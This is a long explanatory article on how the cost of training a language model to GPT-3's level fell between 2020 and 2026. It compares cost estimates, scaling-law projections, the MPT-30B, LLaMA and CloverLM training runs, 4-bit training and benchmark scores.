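# The falling cost of training a language model to GPT-3's level since 2020

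## What GPT-3 cost to train in 2020

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. It was the largest model of its kind when the AI company OpenAI published it in May 2020. The standard figure for its training cost soon became $4.6 million. In 2022 MosaicML, a start-up selling software for training models, put the price of a model of the same quality at about $450,000. In 2026 a research group trained CloverLM, which comes close to GPT-3's test scores, for $10,000 or less.

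Those figures are not directly comparable, though together they suggest that the price fell more than 400-fold in six years. The $4.6 million is an outsider's estimate of the cost of renting enough chips, the $450,000 is a projection from a formula, and the $10,000 is the cost of an actual training run. OpenAI does not disclose what it paid, so the starting figure is also uncertain, by roughly a factor of ten.

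### The model and the cost formula

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text, so a lower loss is better. Researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, to predict the loss from the number of parameters and tokens. A model is compute-optimal if its balance of parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for the amount of computing used.

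GPT-3 is a base model, which means OpenAI trained it only to predict text, with no later training to follow instructions. To get a translation from it, a user might write a few English words with their French equivalents, then an English word alone, so that the model continues the pattern. Testing a model with a few worked examples like these is called few-shot, and testing it with none is called zero-shot. "GPT-3 level" can mean either a similar loss or similar scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and a model can match GPT-3 on one but not the other.

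The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which for GPT-3 gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's own count is 3.14 × 10²³. Turning this into dollars takes two more numbers:

cost = (FLOP ÷ achieved FLOP per second per chip) × price per chip-hour

with the seconds converted to hours. The part in brackets is the number of chip-hours, and the bill is the same whether a thousand chips run for ten weeks or ten thousand for one. The achieved speed is always well below the theoretical peak on the chip's data sheet, and the ratio of the two is the utilisation. Cloud companies charge least for spot capacity, which they can interrupt, and most for on-demand use with no commitment. Reserved capacity, for customers who commit to a year or more, costs less than on-demand.

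The training run cost is the price of the computing for the final, successful run. It excludes staff, data, experiments and failed attempts. It can fall because chips get cheaper or faster, because engineers use them more efficiently, or because better methods and data reduce the FLOP needed for a given performance. Researchers call this last cause algorithmic progress.

### Lambda's $4.6 million

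The famous estimate of $4.6 million comes from Chuan Li, chief science officer of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI training runs. In June 2020, Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* estimated the cost of training on the V100, the NVIDIA chip that OpenAI had used. At an assumed 28 trillion FLOP per second, a single V100 would need 355 years to perform the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP required. That is 3.1 million hours, which at $1.50 an hour comes to a little under $4.7 million, though Li gave it as $4.6 million.

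Li got the figure of 28 trillion operations per second by doubling the V100's theoretical speed on 32-bit numbers, 14 trillion, because training mostly uses shorter, 16-bit numbers. The chip also has special circuits (Tensor Cores) with a theoretical speed of 112 trillion. Li did not expect an eightfold gain from them in practice, because the usual speed-up was just under two times for image models and up to four times for some language models. So although Li called the 28 trillion "theoretical", it was in effect a guess at the speed a real run would reach.

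The price is a little ambiguous too. Li calls it the lowest three-year reserved price on the market in the main text, but Lambda's own price for a V100 in a footnote. Either way, it is a price that Lambda would have charged a customer, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

No one could have carried out the calculation as described, because GPT-3's parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and the largest GPU of the time held 48. Li told the technology site TechTalks, for its article *The GPT-3 economy*, that the calculation was "extremely simplified". He said a real run needs many GPUs, which lose time passing data to one another, so the true cost would be above $4.6 million. People mostly dropped these caveats when they repeated the figure. In 2024, Meyer wrote in Fortune, in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, that Lambda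 had suggested GPT-3 "cost over $4.6 million to train", although Li had written that it "would" cost that much.

### How fast the chips really ran

Li's guess about speed was a good one. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's figure of 24.6 trillion FLOP per second per V100 during GPT-3's training. The paper lists the chip's peak as 125 trillion, so utilisation was just under 20%.

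At this speed the run takes about 3.55 million chip-hours, and at Lambda's price of $1.50 per chip-hour, it costs $5.3 million. Li was right that the real run would cost more, but only by about 14%. Patterson and colleagues also list 10,000 chips and 14.8 days, neither of which affects the cost. Later writers sometimes repeat these figures as facts about the run, but the chip count is a suggestion from an NVIDIA press release, and the days come from dividing the total chip-hours by that count.

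*Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about the energy used in training, unrealistically assumes in its GPT-3 estimate that the chip runs at 130 trillion FLOP per second, the peak speed of the fastest V100 on sale. At that speed, one chip would finish in 77 years, and the run would cost only about $1 million at Lambda's price.

### Renting or owning

OpenAI gave both the FLOP and the speed for the final run, so nearly all the remaining disagreement about its cost is over the hourly price of a V100.

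In 2022, Ben Cottier, a researcher who has made several of the most detailed public estimates of training costs, estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. He generally started from on-demand cloud prices and applied a discount for developers who commit to long rentals or own their chips. VentureBeat had earlier written that OpenAI "reportedly" spent the same amount on GPT-3. It gave no source and did not say whether the figure included experiments, so it is weak support for Cottier's estimate at best.

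Within months Cottier had also produced a figure about a tenth as large, in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. This time he used the purchase price of a V100 instead of rental prices. He assumed that a developer buys one for about $9,000 and uses it around the clock for two years, which comes to $0.52 an hour. He also assumed 35% utilisation for every model in his dataset. GPT-3 came out at $1.1 million, or $700,000 if he used the average price trend for all GPUs instead of the V100's own price. Replacing the 35% with the speed OpenAI reported raises the $1.1 million to about $1.8 million. Electricity would add only about $167,000.

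Cottier thought the method probably underestimated costs. His overall best guess was that true costs were twice the calculated value, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 10 times that value. For GPT-3, that means about $2.2 million, with an interval from $0.4 million to $11 million.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later used a more careful method. It counts the servers and network cables around the chips as well as the chips themselves. It assumes this equipment loses about 28% of its value each year as better hardware comes out, and charges a training run only for the value lost during the run, which is called amortisation. Buying the chips outright would have cost far more, about $115 million for 10,000 V100s at the 2018 price of $11,458 each, not including servers. With the paper's inputs and OpenAI's reported speed, GPT-3's final training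 run comes to roughly $1.8 million, at about $0.50 per chip-hour.

Cottier and colleagues also priced training runs at historical cloud rates. By default they used the rates for a three-year commitment, because quotes they had requested from cloud companies suggested that large customers pay less than the list price. Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* gives GPT-3's cost at cloud prices as $4,324,883, which is far more precise than the method can support.

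Dividing each estimate by the 3.55 million chip-hours of the real run puts them on one scale:

| Estimate for the final run | Basis | Cost | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips bought and used for two years | $1.1 million | $0.31 |
| Cottier and colleagues, worked out for GPT-3 | Amortised chips, servers and network | $1.8 million | $0.50 |
| Voronoi | Historical cloud prices | $4.3 million | $1.22 |
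| Li | Lambda's rental price | $4.6 million | $1.30 |
| Cottier's 2022 estimate | Cloud prices, adjusted | $12 million | $3.38 |

Actual prices in 2020 covered much of this range. TechTalks found that Amazon charged $10 to $30 an hour for a server with eight V100s, depending on the plan, or $1.25 to $3.75 per chip. At those prices, training GPT-3 would have cost $4.4 million to $13.3 million.

Cottier and colleagues warn that public cloud prices are unreliable for individual models when the developer has a partnership with a cloud provider, as OpenAI had with Microsoft. On average, their cloud estimates are about twice their amortised ones. The computing for GPT-3's final run therefore probably cost its owner closer to $2 million than to $12 million, though what Microsoft charged OpenAI is unknown. For someone without a cluster who wanted to rent the computing to train the same model in 2020,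 $4.6 million to $5.3 million is a reasonable figure at the cheap end of the market. This rental price is also the fairer starting point for comparisons with later models whose makers rented their chips.

### From the final run to the whole project

Developing a model takes more computing than the final training run. Researchers first try out settings on smaller models, some large runs fail, and the team tests the result afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and according to Cottier and colleagues, the seven smaller ones took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 14% of what the largest one took. That figure is a lower bound on this extra computing, since it leaves out everything OpenAI tried and did not publish.

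Estimates of how much the whole project cost relative to the final training run are educated guesses. TechTalks reported one expert's view that the research costs 1.5 to 5 times as much as the final run. Adding that to Lambda's $4.6 million gives a total of $11.5 million to $27.6 million. In 2022 Cottier assumed that the whole project cost about three times as much as the final run, with a range of two to five, and estimated $49 million for GPT-3, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. Three times a $12 million final run is only $36 million. His estimate is probably higher because he multiplied whole ranges, whose long upper ends raise the average.

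By 2024 the multiple had fallen to a median of 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4, and the price per hour had fallen much further. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at $4 million, less than Lambda's figure for the final run alone.

The same study also estimates staff costs. For GPT-3 and three other large models, pay and equity for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, and hardware made up 47% to 64%. If GPT-3's hardware share was within that range, the whole project cost roughly $6 million to $8.5 million. The staff estimate is uncertain because it is based on the 25 contributors to GPT-3, a guess at how much of their time each one gave, and pay data that may not fit OpenAI in 2020, when its equity was hard to value.

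Outsiders' guesses about unpublished experiments can be unreliable. Patterson and colleagues describe an earlier estimate, made by other researchers, of the emissions from a Google project that searched automatically for better model designs. The estimate was 88 times too high. The outsiders had assumed that Google tested each design at full size, when it had used small stand-ins, and this mistake accounted for a factor of almost 19. Differences in chips and data centres accounted for the rest.

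Even the broadest GPT-3 estimates, from Cottier and colleagues, exclude the cost of acquiring training data, the data centre beyond the training cluster, the wages of the people who run it, and interest on loans to buy the hardware. None of the estimates covers the cost of running GPT-3 for customers.

How far the price has fallen depends on the estimate used for GPT-3. Measured against MosaicML's $450,000, the cost fell by a factor of 2.4 if GPT-3's final run cost $1.1 million, by 10 if it cost $4.6 million and by 27 if it cost $12 million. Measured against $10,000, the factors are 110, 460 and 1,200. Starting from $49 million would give a factor of nearly 5,000, but that compares the cost of a whole research project with the cost of a single training run.

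## MosaicML's 2022 projection of GPT-3 quality for under $500,000

In *Mosaic LLMs*, a company blog post of September 2022, Venigalla and Linden Li wrote that training a model of GPT-3 quality on MosaicML's platform cost roughly $450,000. MosaicML had not finished such a model. It had measured how fast its chips trained models of various sizes, and it used a published scaling law to work out what model size and amount of training text should match GPT-3. A footnote defines quality as "predicted eval loss", the loss given by the scaling law, so "GPT-3 quality" did not refer to any benchmark score.

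MosaicML also wanted to correct the common belief that a model of GPT-3's quality would cost more than $500,000 to train. About 80% of the Twitter and LinkedIn users it had polled expected this, and around 60% expected a cost of more than $1 million.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

After GPT-3, developers improved language models mostly by making them larger, while still training them on around 300 billion tokens of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI lab DeepMind tested whether this was a good use of computing by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

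To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on nearly every test. But Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost twice as much as GPT-3, so its success did not show that GPT-3's level was available for less. For that, MosaicML relied on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their results:

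L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because even that model couldn't predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With GPT-3's numbers, the second term is 0.061 and the third is 0.251, so about four-fifths of the loss GPT-3 could have avoided came from too little text.

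A smaller model trained on more text might reach GPT-3's loss with less computing. MosaicML chose 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens. Training that model takes 6 × 30 billion × 610 billion = 1.10 × 10²³ FLOP, or 35% of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³. MosaicML gave predicted losses of 2.071 for the smaller model and 2.078 for GPT-3.

### From computing to dollars

MosaicML timed its models on 256 A100s, the NVIDIA chips that succeeded the V100, and reported utilisation of 40% or more. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 125 trillion, five times what OpenAI got from a V100. At that speed, the 30-billion-parameter model would take about 244,000 chip-hours, or 40 days on 256 chips. A total of $450,000 is therefore $1.84 per chip-hour.

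GPT-3 cost $5.3 million at Lambda's price and the speed OpenAI reported, so MosaicML's projected cost was 12 times lower. The scaling law cut the cost by a factor of 2.9, and faster chips and higher utilisation cut it by a further factor of 5.1. A somewhat higher hourly price offset a little of the gain.

The price was realistic for that amount of computing. Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, put the theoretical minimum for the same model at $326,000. He assumed $1.50 per A100-hour, a typical price for large clusters according to a survey by his research firm, SemiAnalysis. Patel noted that MosaicML was offering its price to customers and that the price included software for managing the training.

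His minimum leaves out the cost of recovering from failures, and so does a projection from measured speed. MosaicML described two of its smaller runs that went wrong. One hung because of a hardware fault, and in the other the loss suddenly jumped. Both had to resume from an earlier saved copy, which means paying for some of the work twice.

### Rechecking the predicted losses

MosaicML's two loss figures do not follow from the constants in the paper. The printed constants give a loss of 2.002 for GPT-3 and 2.007 for the smaller model, which makes the smaller model slightly worse instead of slightly better. Changing β from 0.28 to 0.27 reproduces MosaicML's figures exactly, so the company probably used the wrong value. The error hardly matters, because the two losses are nearly equal either way.

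A more serious problem was that the formula's constants had been fitted badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its point. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values, because they had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. Rounding made the fit worse still. The source files of DeepMind's paper give the unrounded β as 0.2849, and using 0.28 instead inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

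The table shows the predicted losses with each set of constants:

| Constants | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | Smaller model (30 billion parameters, 610 billion tokens) | Smaller model compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venigalla and Li (β = 0.27) | 2.078 | 2.071 | 0.007 better |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2.002 | 2.007 | 0.005 worse |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.976 | 1.987 | 0.011 worse |
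| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.009 | 2.029 | 0.020 worse |

Cutting the model from 175 billion to 30 billion parameters adds about 0.05 to the loss with every set of constants. The extra 310 billion tokens lower the loss by 0.045 with the printed constants but by only 0.030 with the corrected ones.

Making up the shortfall of 0.02 takes many more tokens, because each additional token helps less than the one before. With the corrected constants, the 30-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 trillion tokens to match GPT-3's predicted loss, 80% more than MosaicML planned. The saving in computing shrinks from 65% to 37%, and the cost at MosaicML's 2022 price rises to about $820,000. The best possible split between model size and data, about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a saving of 39%.

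These numbers are also imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the losses from the chart only to within about 0.01, and the standard error of B is more than half of B. Still, the smaller model also falls short with DeepMind's own unrounded constants.

The correction did not change the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio in three ways, and only the faulty formula gave a different answer, about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. The corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also tested the original guidance under various changes to the analysis and confirmed it.

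The error had a greater effect on a separate projection that Ben Cottier made in 2022. He used the printed formula to find the least computation that would give GPT-3's predicted loss, and got 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens and 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same computation as in MosaicML's projection. Cottier estimated that this would cost $290,000 for a developer with its own chips (90% interval: $120,000 to $780,000) and $960,000 at on-demand cloud prices ($380,000 to $2.6 million). The estimates differ because he assumed that owning chips costs 70% less than renting them on demand.

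Cottier had less confidence in this projection than in his estimate for the original GPT-3. Its 78 tokens per parameter are close to the faulty ratio. With the corrected constants, his model falls 0.028 short of GPT-3 and would need about 3.8 trillion tokens to match it, which would take more computing than training GPT-3 did.

### Predicted loss and GPT-3's own loss

None of these figures is GPT-3's actual loss. The formula describes models that DeepMind trained on its own collection of text, whereas OpenAI used a different mix of text and divided it into tokens differently. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, 60% of OpenAI's mix came from filtered web pages and 22% from a second, more selective web collection.

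Both differences affect the loss, which is an average per token, because longer tokens are harder to guess and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Researchers can remove the effect of token length by measuring the loss in bits per byte of text. On this measure, Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 on computer code and 0.675 on a collection of books.

The Chinchilla formula was further off for a model from another lab. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a measured loss of 1.85, while the formula gives 1.99 with either the printed or the corrected constants. That error of 0.14 is seven times the 0.02 shortfall that the correction revealed.

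Even the ranking of two models by loss can depend on the text they are tested on. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, reports a lower loss for GPT-3 than for Gopher on a collection of web pages (0.624 against 0.677 bits per byte) but a higher one on a collection of books (0.802 against 0.712).

MosaicML needed only the difference between two losses, and some of these errors cancel out when the same formula gives both. But that difference is between two hypothetical DeepMind models, one with GPT-3's size and token count, so it doesn't reflect the quality of OpenAI's or MosaicML's data and methods. The formula also has to be extrapolated, since GPT-3 is about ten times as large as the largest model used to fit it.

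A model with the same predicted loss as GPT-3 could score well above or below it on benchmarks. Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and trained on as many tokens, and the formula predicts that its loss would be only 0.009 lower. But on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

### The finished model

In June 2023 MosaicML released MPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Within days, Databricks, a data software company, agreed to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion (Willison, 2023). Databricks' *MPT-30B* reports that MosaicML trained the model on 1.05 trillion tokens, more than the projected 610 billion. The training took 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP, so it used 60% of GPT-3's computing instead of the projected 35%.

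The token count is close to the 1.1 trillion that the corrected formula gives, though the correction was published a year later. The match may be a coincidence, because rival open models of similar size were also being trained on 1 trillion to 1.4 trillion tokens.

MPT-30B beat GPT-3 on six of nine zero-shot measures. MosaicML tested its own model but took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper, so small differences in testing methods could affect the result. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists scores from an outside leaderboard that also show MPT-30B modestly ahead. With five worked examples, it scored 48.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, it scored 82.4% with ten examples, compared with 79.3% for GPT-3 in a separate few-shot test.

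MPT-30B's benchmark scores were at GPT-3's level or a little above. This does not confirm the $450,000 projection, which was for a model trained on 42% fewer tokens. It does not refute the projection either, because MosaicML used part of MPT-30B's training for computer code and long documents, which the comparison with GPT-3 hardly tests, and a model built only to match GPT-3 might have needed less training.

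MosaicML reported average utilisation of just over 46% on A100s, and in June 2023 it charged $2.50 per A100-hour for reserved clusters. At that speed and price, training MPT-30B on a trillion tokens would take about 348,000 chip-hours and cost $870,000, and the full 1.05 trillion would cost about $915,000. Even the 610 billion tokens of the original projection would have cost $530,000, more than the $500,000 in the blog post's title.

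MosaicML's chief executive, Naveen Rao, gave a lower figure of $700,000 in an interview for VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*. If the whole run had used A100s, that would be about $1.91 per chip-hour, close to the price implied in 2022. Rao may instead have been quoting the cost on the newer H100, which MosaicML used for the last part of the training. MosaicML charged twice as much for an H100 but found it 2.44 times as fast, so training on a trillion tokens would cost about $710,000.

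Depending on which of these figures is right, MPT-30B cost between an eighth and a fifth of what renting the computing for GPT-3 would have cost in 2020. MosaicML's press release, reprinted in AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023), described the cost as "orders of magnitude lower" than estimates for GPT-3. That phrase implies a factor of at least 100, but even Cottier's $49 million for the whole GPT-3 project is less than 100 times the cost of MPT-30B's final run. SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023) used the same phrase for the amount of computing, which was only 40% lower than GPT-3's.

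MosaicML had a commercial reason to make training look cheap. Its chief scientist, Jonathan Frankle, told SiliconANGLE that the release was "in some sense" a demonstration and that the company was training models of this size for customers. But because it sold such training runs, customers could buy training at its hourly rates.

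## Open models trained to GPT-3's scores, and what they cost

Several open models, including MPT-30B, reached roughly GPT-3's scores between 2022 and 2026. Most of the teams that trained them published how many chips they used and for how long, so the cost of these runs is much less uncertain than GPT-3's. The cheapest to train, CloverLM, matches GPT-3 only on some kinds of test.

### From OPT-175B to LLaMA-13B

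Meta trained OPT-175B as a copy of GPT-3 and released it in May 2022 so that outside researchers could study a model of that size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters and mostly GPT-3's settings. Meta trained it on about 300 billion tokens from a collection of only 180 billion, so much of the text was used twice. The run took as much computing as GPT-3's but used A100 GPUs instead of V100s.

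Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $1.7 million (90% interval: $1.5 million to $2.3 million) and the whole project cost $6 million ($4 million to $10 million). His 2022 estimate for GPT-3's final run was $12 million, seven times as much. Most of the drop in cost came from better chips, since the training recipe was nearly the same.

Even for a finished run, the cost depends on whether you count lost time. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) puts OPT-175B's training at 34 days on 992 A100s, or 809,472 chip-hours. But the run took about two months, with at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. Renting all 992 chips for that whole period would mean paying for 1.4 million chip-hours, or $3 million at the $2.10 an hour implied by Cottier's estimate.

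Without worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks. Nine months later, another Meta team, Touvron and colleagues, got better results with a quarter of the computing. They trained LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in 135,168 A100-hours. They gave no cost in dollars, but at the A100 prices SemiAnalysis and MosaicML quoted that year, $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, the run would cost $203,000 to $338,000.

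LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of seven common-sense tests and lost narrowly on the other two. It also scored higher on reading comprehension, MMLU (46.9% against 43.9%) and factual questions. Its final training run was a small part of the compute Meta used to develop the four LLaMA models. That development took 2,048 A100s about five months, roughly four times the chip-hours of the four final runs combined.

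A model that costs little to train is not necessarily comparable with GPT-3. *FLM-101B* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports training a model with 101 billion parameters for $100,000. The model started with 16 billion parameters and was enlarged twice during training, so it processed most of the text while it was small. Training took 21.5 days, compared with an estimated 77 days at full size throughout. But FLM-101B scored only 28.3% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Nearly half of its training text was Chinese, which left less English for tests like MMLU.

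### CloverLM

CloverLM comes from a group based at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. In the abstract of its paper, *Speedrunning GPT3* (2026), the group says it aimed for zero-shot performance similar to that of GPT-3 and OPT-175B at very low cost. The group claims "no technical novelty". It combined 4-bit arithmetic, carefully selected training text and software improvements that others could also use.

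Schultheis, Vlassis and colleagues (2026) trained CloverLM, a model with about 4.06 billion parameters, on 309 billion tokens, according to the model's online description. Training took about eight days on eight B300s, a recent NVIDIA chip, and used 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula.

The abstract of IST-DASLab's *CloverLM* lists about 1,600 chip-hours for the main run, at a cost of $5,600 at spot prices or $10,000 on demand. The online description gives a range of $4,600 to $10,700. Both cost estimates are based on a cloud company's prices, and the abstract states that its figures cover only the main run. *CloverLM* provides the code and a prepared copy of the training text, so anyone can check the figures by repeating the run.

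| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost of the final run | Result against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.55 million (V100) | $4.6 million (Lambda) | MMLU 43.9 |
| OPT-175B (May 2022) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 809,000 (A100) | $1.7 million (Cottier) | Similar on most zero-shot tasks; MMLU 31.8 |
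| LLaMA-13B (February 2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,000 (A100) | $203,000 to $338,000 (chip-hours × 2023 prices) | Ahead on most tests; MMLU 46.9 |
| MPT-30B (June 2023) | 30 billion | 1.05 trillion | 1.89 × 10²³ | About 366,000 (if all A100) | $700,000 (Rao) to $915,000 (MosaicML's prices) | Ahead on six of nine zero-shot measures; MMLU 48.0 |
| FLM-101B (2023) | 16 billion, growing to 101 billion | 312 billion | 5.3 × 10²² | 101,000 (A800) | $100,000 (its developers) | Well behind; MMLU 28.3 |
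| CloverLM (2026) | 4 billion | 309 billion | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 1,600 (B300) | $4,600 to $10,700 (its developers) | Close on multiple choice, well behind on recall; MMLU 41.9 |

### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers have commonly stored these numbers in 16 bits each, and more recently in 8. CloverLM used NVFP4, a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's newest chips support directly.

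Four bits can represent only 15 different values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. The software therefore divides the numbers into groups of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale for each group. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 turns it into 6. A parameter of 0.011 becomes 2.2, which the software rounds to 2, representing 0.010. Another scale applies to the whole table.

Circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and the numbers take less time to fetch from memory. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 4-bit multiplication is four times as fast as 16-bit on its GB200 chips and six times as fast on its GB300s. The speedup for a complete training run is smaller, because some of the work still needs longer numbers.

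If rounding always pushed the adjustments to the parameters in the same direction, the errors would build up and the parameters would drift from their correct values. The usual remedy is to round at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 one time out of five, so the average is right. But the individual values are less accurate, with a mean squared error 2.6 times that of rounding to the nearest value.

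CloverLM used a better method, developed in *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026). It first mixes neighbouring values together at random, which spreads out unusually large ones, and rounds the results to the nearest value. It then adjusts each group's scale to cancel the bias, and rounds only the scale at random. This keeps the average correct, and the error is 4% larger than with plain rounding to the nearest value.

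NVIDIA's own test suggests that 4-bit training can nearly match the quality of 8-bit training. Its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4-bit numbers and once in 8-bit. The 4-bit version scored 76.6% on MMLU and the 8-bit version 77.4%. The gap was larger on programming, where the 4-bit version scored 56.7% and the 8-bit version 59.5%.

### Less computing and cheaper computing

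At the prices given in the abstract, CloverLM's final training run cost 460 to 820 times less than the $4.6 million Lambda estimated for GPT-3, because it used 42 times less compute and each FLOP was 11 to 20 times cheaper.

Computing got cheaper even though the chips cost more to rent. The B300s cost $3.50 to $6.25 an hour each, compared with $1.50 for a V100 in Lambda's estimate. But each B300 achieved about 1,300 trillion FLOP per second, 47 times the speed Lambda assumed for a V100.

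At CloverLM's price per FLOP, following GPT-3's original recipe would cost about $230,000 to $420,000. This assumes 4-bit training would work as well and run as fast for a model 43 times the size of CloverLM. Panferov and colleagues had tested their method on models of up to 1.9 billion parameters. Training would take almost a year on the same eight chips.

The 42-fold saving in computing is harder to interpret because it counts only if CloverLM is as good as GPT-3. By MosaicML's definition of quality it isn't, because the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.17 for a model of CloverLM's size and token count, which is worse than the 2.01 it predicts for GPT-3. By the same formula, reaching GPT-3's predicted loss would take at least 25 times as much computing as CloverLM used. However, the formula doesn't account for better training text or a better design, and CloverLM's claim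 to match GPT-3 rests on its test scores.

### What the tests ask

The table compares CloverLM's scores with those of GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in Meta's 2023 series. All scores are percentages, and every test except MMLU is zero-shot.

| Test | What it asks for | CloverLM | GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Answers to school science questions | 72.4 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
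| ARC-Challenge | Answers to harder school science questions | 50.9 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| PIQA | The better of two ways to do an everyday task | 80.6 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible ending to a short description | 71.7 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| MMLU (few-shot) | Answers to exam questions in 57 subjects | 41.9 | 43.9 | 35.1 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage from a novel | 61.1 | 76.2 | – |
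| Natural Questions | Answers from memory to questions typed into Google | 7.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |

On the first four tests, which are multiple choice, CloverLM averages 68.9 and GPT-3 averages 70.0. CloverLM scores seven points lower on HellaSwag, but its lead on ARC-Easy partly offsets this in the average.

The comparison also depends on how the tests are scored. For a base model, the testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the highest, usually after some adjustment. For GPT-3's ARC scores, OpenAI divided each answer's probability by its probability without the question, and the table gives CloverLM's scores on the same basis. With no adjustment, CloverLM gets 80.0 on ARC-Easy instead of 72.4, so the choice of method matters more than the 1.1-point gap between the two averages. LLaMA-7B's ARC scores use another adjustment, so small differences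 from the other two models mean little.

CloverLM is far behind GPT-3 on LAMBADA and Natural Questions. Schultheis and colleagues attribute this to its size. A model has to store facts in its parameters, and CloverLM has 1/43 as many as GPT-3. Multiple-choice questions are easier because the model only has to rate the right answer as more likely than the wrong ones, whereas for Natural Questions it must produce the right name or date itself.

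LLaMA-7B is 25 times smaller than GPT-3 and still beats it on Natural Questions, so size cannot be the whole explanation. LLaMA-7B was trained on three times as many tokens as CloverLM, including Wikipedia, where the test's answers come from. The two models have almost the same average on the four multiple-choice tests, but CloverLM is much better at MMLU and much worse at Natural Questions, which suggests that the choice of training text matters too.

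The same is probably true of LAMBADA, which tests understanding of a passage more than knowledge of facts. CloverLM was trained on ClimbMix, a text collection from NVIDIA researchers, who describe their method in Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), *CLIMB*. They used that method to train a model with about 1 billion parameters, which scored eight points higher than Meta's Llama 3.2 of similar size on ARC-Easy but four points lower on LAMBADA.

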